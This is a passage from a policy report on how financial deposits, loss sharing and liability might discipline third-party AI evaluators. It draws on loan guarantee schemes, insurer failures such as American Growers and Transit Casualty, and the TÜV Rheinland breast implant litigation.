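A loss share wouldn't have solved every problem with Bounce Back. Thousands of businesses broke the rules by borrowing from more than one lender, which a lender couldn't detect from its own records. The scheme's administrator didn't introduce a way to compare applications until June 2020, after lenders had made 61% of the loans by value. Hayhoe thinks an earlier check could have prevented hundreds of millions of pounds of fraud and error. AI evaluators could have a similar problem if a developer left one evaluator after a bad result and hired another without telling it about the first. A shared register of assessments would deal with this more directly than a larger deposit.

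The full guarantee also had benefits. Lenders had been slow to make small loans when they carried 20% of the risk, and small businesses were running out of cash. The British Business Bank's *Module 9 Opening Submissions* (2025) argues that government guarantees ensured lenders were willing and able to lend, and that this kept businesses open and saved jobs. An evaluator that had to carry a large loss might refuse the most difficult assessments.

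Britain still makes lenders share losses in ordinary times. The current Growth Guarantee Scheme covers 70% of each loan, and the government had paid out on 6.5% of the scheme's loans by June 2026 (British Business Bank, 2026). Many of those loans are too new for a fair comparison with the pandemic schemes. HM Treasury says in its *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) that it may use lessons from the scheme in a future crisis, though the design wouldn't suit every emergency.

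### A partial share in ordinary times: SBA loans

The SBA's main programme, 7(a), normally guarantees 85% of loans of up to $150,000 and 75% of larger ones. The lender bears the risk on the rest. The SBA lets experienced lenders approve many loans without asking it first.

Business Loan Express was one of these lenders. In 2007, the former head of its Michigan office, Patrick Harrington, pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud involving about $77 million of loans. Many of the loans were for buying petrol stations and small shops. Buyers were supposed to invest some of their own money, and the office sent the SBA false evidence that they had. The fraud happened even though the lender carried part of the loss on these loans.

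One reason may be that an employee who approves a bad loan doesn't personally bear the loss. A manager whose pay or promotion depends on the volume of lending can gain from a loan that hurts the company. The same could happen inside an AI evaluator if it paid staff for finishing assessments quickly.

A 7(a) lender can also sell the guaranteed part of a loan to investors, often for more than its face value. Suppose a lender makes a $1 million loan and sells the guaranteed $750,000 at a 10% premium, earning $75,000 immediately. If the borrower later defaults and the total loss is $200,000, the lender bears a quarter of it, or $50,000, and still gains $25,000 before its other costs. A guarantor that looked only at the lender's 25% share would greatly overestimate how much the lender had to lose.

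The SBA's inspector general found in 2007 that the agency had known about problems at Business Loan Express for years but had kept renewing the lender's authority to approve loans and paying its claims. The inspector general also saw a conflict in letting officials who promoted lending help decide whether to discipline lenders. Making the lender share losses may have made matters worse if it reassured officials that the lender would protect its own interests.

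The SBA still struggles with oversight. Coleman (2026) reports in *Inspector General Calls for More Oversight of Nonbank Lenders, LSPs and Agents* that the agency's inspector general wants closer supervision of lenders and the agents they rely on. Agents are a weak point because they can earn a fee for bringing in a borrower without bearing any loss on the loan. A specialist subcontractor could be in the same position if only the main AI evaluator had to put up a deposit.

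#### Looser rules, then tighter ones

In 2023, the SBA simplified its lending rules and let lenders use their own credit policies for loans of up to $500,000. It also opened the programme to more non-bank lenders. In 2025, it brought back stricter credit standards, lowered the limit for its simplified loans to $350,000 and restored fees it had waived. The agency said that defaults had risen and that the programme had run a deficit of about $397 million in the 2024 financial year.

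The normal guarantee percentages didn't change during these years, so any increase in defaults came from something other than the loss share. The looser rules may have been responsible, as the SBA argued when it reversed them. But interest rates had also risen sharply, and most 7(a) loans have variable rates, so some careful borrowers would have struggled anyway. Waiving fees added to the deficit whether or not the loans were good.

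The SBA also tried taking over one of the lenders' jobs, checking whether borrowers were eligible. Its central checks missed several major requirements, including whether a business was in a foreign country, and it has since handed the job back to lenders, according to Coleman Report's *SBA OIG Highlights Major Risks, Fraud Cases, and Audit Findings*. A government that takes over a private firm's work has to be able to do it better, and an AI regulator with few technical staff might not be able to.

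#### Refusing to pay for faulty work

The SBA can reduce or refuse a guarantee payment if the lender broke SBA rules. After a default, a servicing centre reviews how the lender made the loan, managed it and tried to recover the money. A lender that made a serious mistake can therefore lose far more than its usual 15% or 25% share of the loss.

This penalty depends on the SBA's willingness to use it. The inspector general recently examined 16 loans for which the SBA had overturned its own reviewers' recommendations to cut or refuse payment. Coleman (2026), in *OIG Challenges $11.5 Million in Paid 7(a) Guaranties*, reports that the inspector general thought the agency had too little support for its decisions. The SBA disagreed after reviewing the loans again. One of the reviews took 20.8 years, by which time any deterrent effect on the people who approved the loan had surely gone.

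### About a third of the loss: Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae's delegated programme for blocks of flats, which began in 1988, gives lenders a much larger share of the losses. Under one common arrangement, the lender pays a third of any loss, as in the earlier mortgage example.

Walker & Dunlop describes the other main arrangement in its accounts. The lender pays all of the loss up to 5% of the loan's unpaid balance, a quarter of the next 20% and a tenth of anything above that, with an overall limit of 20% of the original loan. On a $10 million loan that the borrower hasn't begun to repay, the two formulas work out as follows:

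| Total loss | Lender pays under the one-third rule | Lender pays under the tiered rule |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $0.17 million | $0.5 million |
| $3 million | $1 million | $1.05 million |
| $6 million | $2 million | $1.35 million |

The two rules cost the lender nearly the same on a $3 million loss. The tiered rule costs more on smaller losses and less on larger ones. Once a loss passes $2.5 million, each further $100,000 costs the lender only $10,000, so the lender has less reason to spend money limiting the damage. For an AI evaluator, a tiered rule would make ordinary mistakes expensive without letting a single disaster destroy the firm. Fannie Mae's percentages would still be too high for very large disasters, because a tenth of a $1 billion loss is $100 million.

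Fannie Mae can double or triple the lender's share of the loss under the tiered rule if a loan doesn't meet its underwriting standards or defaults within a year. An early default is a sign that the lender misjudged the borrower, while a default eight years later may have more to do with the local economy. An AI regulator could similarly charge an evaluator more if a serious defect appeared soon after a favourable verdict and before the developer had changed the model.

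#### The loss record

During the financial crisis that began in 2008, the share of Fannie Mae's loans on blocks of flats in serious delinquency stayed below 1%, while the share for its ordinary home loans rose above 5%. For loans on blocks of flats that had been bundled by banks and sold to investors, it rose above 10%. Those banks usually kept little of the risk, so the comparison is encouraging for loss sharing.

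Freddie Mac's record complicates that conclusion. Like Fannie Mae, it finances blocks of flats, but in its main programme it traditionally reviewed each loan itself before buying it and didn't make lenders share the losses. Its serious delinquency rate during the crisis was even lower than Fannie Mae's. Both companies turned away many of the riskier loans that other investors bought, so their standards may explain more of their low delinquency rates than their loss-sharing rules do.

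The Freddie Mac comparison suggests that direct checking can work as well as a loss share. Freddie Mac could review every loan on a block of flats because each one was large. A government that expected only 50 major AI assessments a year could perhaps review each one too, if it could hire enough reviewers.

#### Fraud since 2023

Several borrowers have deceived these lenders about prices and income. In one scheme, investors bought an apartment complex in Cincinnati for $70 million but gave the lender and Fannie Mae a false contract with a price of nearly $96 million. They received a loan of more than $74 million, which exceeded the real price. One of them, Boruch Drillman, pleaded guilty in 2023.

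A lender that carries a third of the loss has a strong reason to find out what a building really cost, but it can still miss a fraud if the borrower, the broker and others who prepare the documents work together. The long run of low losses may even have made lenders more trusting. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have since tightened their rules on checking documents and the sources of borrowers' money.

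Lenders can lose more than their agreed share, because Fannie Mae can make them buy back a loan or cover the whole loss if facts they vouched for prove false. JLL and Walker & Dunlop have both reported such costs since 2023. Buying back a $74 million loan on a building worth $60 million would cost the lender $14 million, compared with less than $5 million under the one-third rule.

An AI evaluator has less power than a lender to demand evidence, so it would be more reasonable to make the evaluator guarantee only the facts it has checked itself.

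### When the delegated firm fails

#### Taylor, Bean & Whitaker

Taylor, Bean & Whitaker was one of the largest American mortgage lenders outside the banking industry. By 2002 it had run short of cash, and employees at Colonial Bank in Alabama helped it hide the shortfall. It first moved money between accounts to hide overdrafts, then sold the bank mortgages that were worthless, didn't exist or already belonged to someone else. Prosecutors described it as a $2.9 billion fraud.

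In August 2009, the FHA suspended the lender, and Ginnie Mae took away its portfolio. The lender filed for bankruptcy and Colonial failed the same month. A court later sentenced the lender's chairman, Lee Farkas, to 30 years in prison.

The lender had promised to buy back faulty loans from Freddie Mac. That promise lost most of its value in the bankruptcy, and Freddie Mac joined the other creditors with a claim of about $1.8 billion. Ginnie Mae had to ensure that investors in its securities were still paid. A loss share would have failed too, because the lender no longer had the money to pay it.

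Several organisations relied on the lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker without knowing what the others knew about it. Fannie Mae stopped doing business with the lender in 2002 after finding problems with loans it had bought, but the lender stayed in business by selling more loans to Freddie Mac. If Fannie Mae had made its reasons public, Freddie Mac and the FHA might have acted years earlier. An AI regulator that removes an evaluator should therefore tell other governments and the evaluator's clients why.

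Farkas's fraud also shows the danger of relying on unfunded promises to share losses. A failing firm will agree to almost any loss share because it doesn't expect to be able to pay. A deposit that someone else already holds avoids this problem.

#### The Higher Education Assistance Foundation

The Higher Education Assistance Foundation was a non-profit that guaranteed student loans made by banks. When a student defaulted, it repaid the bank and then claimed the money back from the federal government. By 1990, it was the largest student-loan guarantor in the country, with about $9 billion of loans outstanding.

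The government normally repaid the foundation's costs in full, and repaid less only if defaults in a year became unusually high. It paid 90% of the part of the year's claims that fell between 5% and 9% of loans in repayment, and 80% of the part above 9%.

Suppose a guarantor has $1 billion of loans in repayment and pays $120 million on defaults in one year. It gets back all of the first $50 million, but loses $4 million on the next $40 million and $6 million on the last $30 million. Its total loss is $10 million, or about 8% of what it paid.

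While defaults were low, this formula gave a guarantor little reason to worry about each new loan. The guarantor could also charge a fee on each loan well before any default, so rapid growth made its finances look healthier than they were. The foundation expanded across the country and guaranteed many loans to students at trade schools, who defaulted much more often than university students. The resulting claims used up its reserves, and in July 1990 it announced that it was close to collapse.

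The federal government stepped in to keep the banks from losing confidence in student loans. It arranged for the student-loan company Sallie Mae to manage the foundation's loans while other guarantors took them over. The government therefore ended up responsible for losses the foundation was supposed to bear.

The foundation was responsible for a share of the losses but had too little money to cover it. An AI evaluator could end up in the same position if it issued many certificates in a few years, spent the fees on hiring and faced claims only later. Being a non-profit wouldn't protect it, since the foundation was also a non-profit. The evaluator's financial backing should grow as it issues certificates, before claims begin.

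Making evaluators share losses only after an unusual number of failures would also work badly for AI. One shared flaw could make all of an evaluator's verdicts fail together, so the evaluator might for years have no financial reason to be careful and then be unable to pay.

### Closer tests of the loss share

A few programmes changed the lender's share of losses partway through, which comes closer to isolating its effect. Britain cut the Recovery Loan guarantee from 80% to 70% on 1 January 2022, raising the lender's share from 20% to 30%. The same lenders were operating in much the same economy a month before and a month after the change. If lenders with more to lose are more careful, loans from early 2022 should have lower default rates than those from late 2021.

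The published figures combine the two groups, so outsiders can't make that comparison. On the same day, the government also lowered the maximum loan and closed the scheme to larger companies, so a researcher would have to compare only loans that qualified under both sets of rules. The change was public by the autumn, so lenders could have rushed their riskier loans through before it took effect.

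The 7(a) programme has a similar dividing line at $150,000. On a loan of that size, the SBA's 85% guarantee leaves the lender with $22,500 at risk. On a loan of $151,000, the guarantee falls to 75% and the lender has $37,750 at risk. The borrowers should be nearly identical, but the lender's stake is about two-thirds larger.

If loans just above the line defaulted less often, the loss share might not be the reason, because lenders can choose the size of a loan. They might offer $150,000 to a doubtful borrower who had asked for $160,000, which would make loans just below the line riskier even if lenders checked every applicant equally well. An unusual number of loans at exactly $150,000 would suggest that lenders were doing this.

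Moving a risky loan into a category with more guarantee coverage protects the lender but not the guarantor. An AI evaluator with a larger deposit at stake for one class of models might similarly persuade a developer to describe its model as belonging to a less dangerous class. The regulator would have to classify each model itself.

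## What do failures of insurers show about thin capital?

An insurer can meet its capital requirement for years and then run out of money within months. Several large American insurers that failed in the 1980s and in 2002 had grown faster than their capital, and their supervisors relied on old or unchecked figures. Most customers were eventually paid, but some waited many years, and other insurers or taxpayers covered part of the cost. An AI evaluator with a small reserve could fail in much the same way.

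### A crop insurer with two supervisors

American Growers, which sold crop insurance under a US government programme, failed in 2002. It was then the largest insurer in the programme, with about 20% of the premiums. The Department of Agriculture's Risk Management Agency (RMA) set the premiums, took part of the losses and paid the company a percentage of premiums to cover its running costs. RMA also had to pay farmers' claims if an insurer couldn't, so American Growers was bearing risk delegated by the government. *Crop Insurance* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains how the company failed.

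Insurers call their capital "surplus". American Growers' surplus didn't keep up with its sales:

| Year | Premiums written | Surplus | Surplus per $100 of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $291 million | $57 million | $19.60 |
| 2001 | $450 million | $75 million | $16.70 |
| 2002, at the start | $632 million for the year | $75 million | $11.90 |
| 2002, by September | $632 million for the year | $11 million | $1.70 |

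To keep the same cushion per dollar of premium as in 2000, the company would have needed about $124 million in 2002. It had bought a competitor's business in 2001. It attracted agents by paying them about $17 for every $100 of premium they brought in, compared with $15 at other companies, and it also took them on resort trips.

Running costs did as much damage as claims. In 2001, the company spent $130 for every $100 that RMA gave it for expenses. Its expenses that year were $191 million, which implies a gap of about $44 million, more than half its surplus. It planned to fill the gap in 2002 with more than $86 million of profit on its policies, which would have beaten its ten-year average. To make that profit possible, it kept more of the risk. Then drought spread across more than a third of the mainland United States, and the company paid out $114 for every $100 of premium on the policies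 where it had kept more risk.

An evaluator's salaries could use up its capital in the same way. If it spends $30 million a year and has $5 million it is free to use, it can survive only two months without income, even if nobody makes a claim. A supervisor that looked only at its deposit would miss this risk.

#### What each supervisor knew

RMA checked whether the company met the programme's rules, while Nebraska's insurance department supervised its overall finances. Each had part of the picture:

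| Date | RMA | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | | Finds weaknesses in finances and management |
| Autumn 2001 | Accepts the company's explanation for failing six of 16 financial ratios | Discusses a special examination |
| May 2002 | Asks Nebraska whether it is planning any action | Says it has asked the company for more information, as it has with others |
| June 2002 | Approves the company for 2003 although it has failed five ratios | |
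| September 2002 | Asks Nebraska again | Postpones the examination to 2003 and starts drafting an agreement to share confidential findings |
| November 2002 | | Takes control of the company before anyone has signed the agreement |

RMA's figures were usually 6 to 18 months old. It didn't ask for a budget for the coming year, so it didn't know that American Growers needed unusually high profits just to pay its bills. Nebraska kept a list of the companies it thought most at risk, but without a confidentiality agreement it couldn't show RMA the list or its examination reports.

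GAO thinks better oversight might have caught the problem in time for the company to correct it. That is plausible, but sharing information might not have been enough. Nebraska knew about the weaknesses and still postponed its examination because it had other priorities and too few resources. RMA's ratios were also a poor guide to which companies would fail. In the 2001 review, four of the other 17 companies failed at least as many ratios as American Growers did. If RMA had removed every company that failed more than four ratios, it would have lost five of its 18 insurers.

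AI evaluators could easily have two supervisors as well, since one firm might hold both a California designation and, if the FRONTIER Act passed, a federal licence. Before either government approves an evaluator, the two should agree to share confidential findings, because drafting an agreement once an evaluator is in trouble takes too long. They should also decide which of them is responsible for checking an evaluator's finances.

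#### Who paid

The farmers were fairly well protected. After Nebraska took control of American Growers, the company's remaining staff settled 52,681 claims worth about $410 million. For the whole 2002 crop year, the company paid about $744 million in claims on $580 million of premium, according to the USDA Risk Management Agency (2004). The difference was more than twice the company's surplus at the start of the year, though federal and private reinsurance (insurance for insurers) covered part of the risk.

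RMA spent another $40.5 million, mostly to keep the company open while it settled claims and moved customers elsewhere. The largest items were wages and benefits ($8.4 million), agents' commissions ($7.6 million), leases and equipment ($6.8 million) and severance pay ($6.4 million). RMA had the right to take over the policies itself, but it didn't have the staff or computer systems to service them and couldn't find a contractor. Nebraska said it would have to liquidate the company unless RMA paid.

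A government that had to replace a failed AI evaluator could have the same problem. A legal right to take over the evaluator's work is of little use without people who can do it. Any money set aside for a replacement should therefore cover several months of the failed firm's wages and rent, plus the cost of repeating unfinished tests.

The government also can't assume that a competitor will take over all the work. Another insurer, Rain and Hail, offered more than $20 million for parts of American Growers' business. According to RMA, it wanted only about a third and none of the past liabilities. RMA refused to waive its rules for the sale, partly because other insurers could have ended up with the worst policies. It then moved 349,185 policies to other companies, assigning about 26,500 of them itself. A rival evaluator might similarly want only a failed firm's easiest clients, leaving the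 developer of the most dangerous model without an evaluator.

RMA now has more of the information it lacked. In 2003, it began asking insurers for their expected profits or losses and a signed statement of any threats to their ability to pay. GAO lists all three of its recommendations as implemented, including the one for written agreements with state regulators.

The parallel with AI evaluators is weakest on the rescue. RMA had a strong reason to spend $40 million on an orderly closure because it had promised to stand behind the farmers' policies. No one guarantees an AI evaluator's verdict in this way.

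### Agents who earned more by selling more

Transit Casualty insured buses and other commercial vehicles until the late 1970s, when it began to expand into much riskier liability insurance, largely through managing general agents who issued policies in its name. Wolf's testimony to Congress for GAO, *Property and Casualty Insurance* (1989), describes a network that included about 1,000 subagents. The main agents could choose customers, commit Transit to policies, handle claims and arrange reinsurance.

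The agents earned commission on the amount of insurance they sold. Suppose an agent with a 10% commission can sell $10 million of policies at a price too low to cover the claims, or $4 million at an adequate price. The agent earns $1 million from the first and $400,000 from the second. The insurer bears the losses, so the agent has a good reason to sell too cheaply.

Transit's premiums, including those for reinsurance it sold to other insurers, grew by 182% between 1979 and 1984. According to its receiver (the official who took over after it failed), managers had no reasonable idea by the end of 1983 how many policies Transit had issued. It had no central register of policies, and its accounts listed 450 reinsurers although it had dealt with about 1,700.

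Mission Insurance, which failed in 1987, is a less clear example of bad incentives for agents. It had specialised in insurance for injured workers before moving into lines where it lacked experience, and its premiums grew by 63% over the same five years. Wolf puts more emphasis on Mission's complicated reinsurance, which it had stopped tracking properly. Mission also paid $13 million in dividends for 1984, when it had an operating loss of $88 million. A capital rule for evaluators should block such payments once losses have reduced a firm's reserves.

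#### Three years between examinations

State regulators examined both companies every three years. Transit's examination for the years to 1980 found some problems, but none that looked serious. The next examination covered the years to 1983, but its report didn't appear until April 1985. The report found weak control over agents and too little money set aside for claims. A court declared Transit insolvent that December.

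Three years between examinations would be far too long for AI evaluators, since an evaluator could issue most of its certificates in that time. A supervisor could instead keep its own register of certificates and require evaluators to enter each one before it took effect. The supervisor would then notice at once if an evaluator's workload doubled, and could ask for more capital or stop the evaluator from taking new clients.

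#### The long wait for payment

Transit's liquidators at first expected losses of about $2 billion, and Mission's about $1.5 billion. Guaranty funds, which charge surviving insurers to pay a failed insurer's customers, had collected over $233 million for Transit and $221 million for Mission by the end of 1987. In *Insurance Industry*, also GAO testimony, Finch (1991) points out that the surviving insurers could recover these charges by raising premiums or, in some states, paying less tax. Policyholders and taxpayers therefore bore much of the cost.

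Transit's own assets eventually paid 87% of policyholders' claims, and guaranty associations paid the other 13%, according to the Missouri Department of Insurance (2013). That is a good result for such a disorganised company, but it took 27 years. In 2001, individual claimants were due only 70 cents on the dollar and companies 60. Insurance Journal reported that the receivership's finance chief expected the process to cost about $340 million and total payments to reach $1.2 billion, or about $28 in costs for each $100 paid out.

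Mission's policyholders received full payment, but its general creditors received only part of their claims. The state was still distributing money in 2008, more than 20 years after the failure (Insurance Journal, 2008).

Late payment can cost victims as much as partial payment. If a hospital could earn 5% a year on its money, $1 million paid 15 years late would be worth the same as about $480,000 paid on time. A bond or deposit for evaluators should therefore allow quick payment of small, clear claims, even if larger disputes take years.

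#### How much was the agents' fault?

The House subcommittee that investigated these failures published its findings in February 1990 as *Failed Promises*. Redman and Scudellari's *A New Look at Evaluating the Financial Condition of Property and Casualty* summarises the main findings: companies delegated too much to agents, charged too little, grew too fast, relied too heavily on reinsurance and had incompetent or sometimes dishonest managers. State regulators also failed to stop them. The report helped make the case for stricter rules on agents, though the Cato Institute's *Should Feds Regulate Insurance Company Solvency* calls it "sensational".

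Agents may have been only part of the problem. According to Insurance Journal's *Transit Casualty Co.'s "Titanic" Insolvency Teaches Many Lessons* (2001), two advisers to Transit's receivership had actuaries examine its competitors and found that more than 90% of those selling the same insurance were also technically insolvent. The finding isn't independent, given the advisers' role. But if it is roughly right, low prices across the market could have ruined Transit even if it had sold every policy itself. Wolf also says that using such agents was common and not necessarily harmful if the insurer controlled them.

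Paying an AI evaluator a fixed fee per certificate would create a similar incentive to do many quick assessments. The risk would be greater if subcontractors with no money at stake could issue certificates in the evaluator's name.

The danger is probably smaller for the most advanced AI models, because so few companies make them that nobody could sell thousands of certificates. It is greater for audits of ordinary business software, where an evaluator could have hundreds of clients. Transit had to pay claims on every policy its agents sold, but an evaluator might owe nothing for a careless certificate. An evaluator could therefore issue large numbers of bad certificates for longer before anyone noticed.

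### Losses that arrive together

A drought is an obvious example of correlated losses because it damages thousands of farms at once, but an earlier mistake at American Growers is closer to what could happen to an AI evaluator. In 1999, the company extended an additional type of crop insurance to rice farmers, and a misplaced decimal point in the price calculation made every rice policy too cheap. Demand was higher than the company expected, and when it realised that losses could exceed its surplus, it stopped accepting applications at the advertised price.

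Farmers who had planned around the insurance sued. The company lost $6 million on the product and paid more than $13 million in fines and settlements, together equal to a quarter of its 1998 surplus. It also borrowed $20 million from an affiliate to strengthen its surplus and bought reinsurance that committed it to more than $60 million in future payments. Selling to more farmers did not protect the company, because the same error affected them all.

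An evaluator that used one faulty test on 50 models would be in a similar position. Its capital requirement could be several times too low if the regulator assumed that its mistakes were unrelated, as the earlier comparison of ten certificates showed. A regulator could reduce this risk by recording which test methods each certificate depends on. If a method proved faulty, it could immediately identify the affected certificates and order new tests. It could also limit how many of an evaluator's certificates depended on any one method.

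An insurer can't stop a drought, but an AI evaluator that discovers a flawed test can repeat it properly before most of the models do any harm. This works only if the evaluator reports the flaw quickly, so a regulator should charge less for mistakes that evaluators report themselves.

#### When a whole industry makes the same mistake

Insurers also tend to fail together. The rating agency A. M. Best counted 372 failures of property and liability insurers between 1969 and 1990, according to Redman and Scudellari. The failures clustered at the end of periods of price competition, with 29 in 1975 and 49 in 1985. Charging low prices can look sensible to each insurer while its competitors do the same, but then all of the insurers face losses at once.

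One insurer's failure can also weaken another. Integrity Insurance, another large failure of the period, had reinsured some of Mission's business. Wolf reports that losses from that reinsurance made up about 13% of Integrity's deficit. An evaluators' mutual fund could connect its members' risks in the same way.

US mortgage insurers and bond insurers both met their capital rules until their losses arrived together after 2007. A bond insurer promises to pay investors if the bond's issuer does not. Insuring mortgages for thousands of unrelated families protects an insurer when one of them loses a job, but does much less when house prices fall and jobs disappear across the country. Fannie Mae later addressed this weakness with a stress-scenario rule for mortgage insurers.

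A stress scenario for an AI evaluator might assume that its most widely used test is worthless and that every certificate relying on it leads to a claim. An AI regulator would have to invent this scenario, without the past recessions that mortgage regulators can use. Even a rough version would show which evaluators depend on a single method, and it could help regulators decide how much re-testing to require.

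### Backing that nobody checked

Vesttoo arranged reinsurance deals that used letters of credit as collateral. In 2023, some of those letters proved fraudulent. Insurers holding them had no bank's promise to pay, whatever amount the letters stated.

The supervisor should check a letter of credit by contacting the bank, using contact details it has found itself, since a forged letter can carry a false telephone number. It should ask whether the bank issued the letter, for how much, until what date and on what conditions, and ask again when the letter comes up for renewal. Leaving the check to the evaluator, or to a broker that earns a fee from the deal, would defeat its purpose.

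Reinsurance can fail even when the promise to pay is genuine. Transit's agents often chose the reinsurers as well as the customers, and Transit didn't check whether those reinsurers could pay. Several were offshore companies with too little capital, and when they went bankrupt, Transit had to pay the claims without their help. The finance chief of Transit's receivership blamed this for the company's failure, Insurance Journal reports. Other reinsurers refused to pay because they thought Transit and its agents had chosen customers badly.

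By 2001, the receivership had collected more than $930 million of that backing from reinsurers, but the money came too late to keep Transit in business. An evaluator would face the same problem if a guarantee from its parent company or insurer paid only after years of argument. The supervisor should read the conditions for payment as carefully as it checks the guarantor's accounts.

Many insurers besides Transit relied heavily on other firms' promises to pay. A GAO study of 2,450 insurers, which Redman and Scudellari cite, found that reinsurers owed nearly 37% of them more than their surplus. For about 6%, the amount due for losses was more than five times their surplus. If an insurer has a surplus of $10 million and reinsurers owe it $50 million, it becomes insolvent if it can't collect just over a fifth of that money, even though its surplus may have looked adequate until then.

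#### False accounts and outside opinions

Supervisors often have to rely on what a firm tells them about its finances. Finch found that state insurance regulators had done little to verify what insurers reported. He also quotes *Failed Promises* as finding that false and misleading accounts had contributed to every insolvency and problem company the subcommittee observed. A company in trouble has the strongest reason to lie, even if most insurers report honestly.

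Regulators' resources varied widely too. In 1988, Connecticut had one reviewer for every 79 company statements, while Arizona had one for every 792. If a reviewer works 230 days a year, Arizona's could spend less than a third of a day on each statement.

Outside experts didn't reliably solve the problem. The American Academy of Actuaries asked state regulators about past failures and found 24 in which someone had given a formal opinion on the money set aside for claims. Regulators described the opinion's conclusion in nine of them, and five of those opinions had no reservations. Nine cases are too few to judge the whole profession, but they are a reason for an AI supervisor to confirm an evaluator's largest assets directly instead of relying on a signed statement from its accountant.

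Ratings gave little warning of this kind of problem either. Redman and Scudellari compared A. M. Best's ratings of insurers with the causes it later gave for their failures. Companies with overstated assets often kept a favourable rating up to the year they failed. Those that failed because of rapid growth usually kept theirs until the final year.

Supervising AI evaluators' finances should be easier than supervising Transit's. A regulator with five IVOs might have to contact ten or 20 banks, insurers and parent companies, rather than Transit's 1,700 reinsurers. It could avoid most of this work by holding each evaluator's deposit itself in government bonds, though it would still have to check any insurance policy or guarantee above the deposit.

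### Why other insurers survived

The drought that ruined American Growers also affected other crop insurers. Losses across the federal programme rose from about $3 billion in 2001 to $4 billion in 2002. Yet other companies took over all of American Growers' eligible policies within a few months. Their lower costs probably helped. They spent about $27 on expenses for every $100 of premium on average, compared with American Growers' $30, so they depended less on a good harvest to pay their staff.

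The government also helped by reinsuring part of the losses, subsidising farmers' premiums and contributing to every company's expenses. The survivors' capital had to cover only part of the damage, so their success doesn't prove that the programme's capital rules would have been enough without this support. American Growers had the same support and still failed, so careful management must have made some difference, unless the other companies had fewer customers in the areas with the worst drought.

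Transit's competitors survived the 1980s mainly because someone gave them more money or time. Some had rich parent companies that added millions of dollars, and others merged. Transit's parent stopped supporting it in 1985, and one of the receivership's advisers blamed the regulator for allowing this. If an AI evaluator gets a lower capital requirement because it has a wealthy parent, the parent should first sign an enforceable guarantee, because otherwise it will be most tempted to withdraw its support when the evaluator needs the money.

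Mortgage insurers, a more recent case, held up in 2020 under the stricter rules that followed their earlier losses. But borrowers also received public relief, and a homeowner who gets help with payments may never default. The rules may well have helped, since an insurer with more cash can wait for relief to work, but the result doesn't show that they would have been enough without it. To judge the capital requirement alone, a researcher would have to estimate how many claims insurers would have faced if the government had done nothing.

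Relief of this kind works because money can fix a missed mortgage payment. If an AI model has already shut down a hospital or destroyed a company's records, a government can compensate the victims, but it can't prevent the loss by allowing more time to pay. Claims would therefore reach an evaluator's capital sooner, and public help would be less likely to eliminate them.

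## What happened when inspectors and auditors had to pay?

Inspectors and auditors are closer to AI evaluators than insurers are, because they also sell a judgement about something another company has made. Courts have sometimes made them pay for wrong judgements, but often more than a decade later. Whether the threat of paying makes them more careful seems to depend on how much they already had to lose. Requiring firms to put up money can also drive some out of business, which helps only if the careless ones leave and enough careful ones stay.

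### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of silicone breast implants. EU law required a notified body to assess its work, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its implants in 2004. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), the company never tested the implants themselves, because its job was to certify the system that produced them.

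In October 2002, PIP began using an unapproved gel instead of the Nusil gel specified in its design file. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. It had sold around a million substandard implants, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). With PIP bankrupt, the women who had received the implants needed someone else to sue. Euronews (2021) reported that a lawyer for TÜV Rheinland suggested the women had made the company a scapegoat because it was solvent.

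#### What the certifier had to check

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved gel. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim damages.

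The outcome therefore depended on whether TÜV Rheinland had seen a warning sign. By the company's count, German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also ruled in its favour.

France's highest civil court disagreed. In the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023), the judges relied on evidence that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its records but hadn't falsified the records of its purchases of Nusil, the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had reviewed the purchasing department in November 2004. The judges called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. A call to Nusil would have exposed the fraud, and so would a surprise visit, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew that auditors were coming.

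TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was much harder than it sounded. Auditors would have had to pick out one gel from many raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that French criminal courts had found the company to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

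PIP bought no gel for most of a year and kept producing, which makes the complexity argument much weaker. The argument would be convincing if PIP had bought 20% too little. But the courts knew which line in the accounts mattered because a criminal investigation had identified it.

An AI evaluator could face a similar dispute. Suppose a developer claims to have run a safety test on every version of a model, but its computing records show no such runs. The evaluator should probably pay for missing the mismatch if it had those records, but not if it saw only the developer's summary. A regulator could avoid years of argument by listing in advance which records evaluators must compare. It should also give evaluators a right to inspect without notice. Transluce couldn't do this at OpenAI, which has to approve each Transluce staff member.

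#### Thirteen years of rulings

French courts reversed course several times on whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon first held the company liable in 2013, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). The company paid €5.8 million in advances to about 1,700 women. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that an appeal court cleared the company in 2015 and the women had to pay the money back. In 2018, the Cour de cassation overturned that decision, according to a government reply to the Assemblée nationale.

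The Toulon court had meanwhile ordered payments of €3,000 each in a second case with about 20,000 victims, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. That comes to about €60 million. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) announced the first appeal ruling to hold the company liable. The Paris appeal court also held it liable in May, but only for the period from September 2006, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

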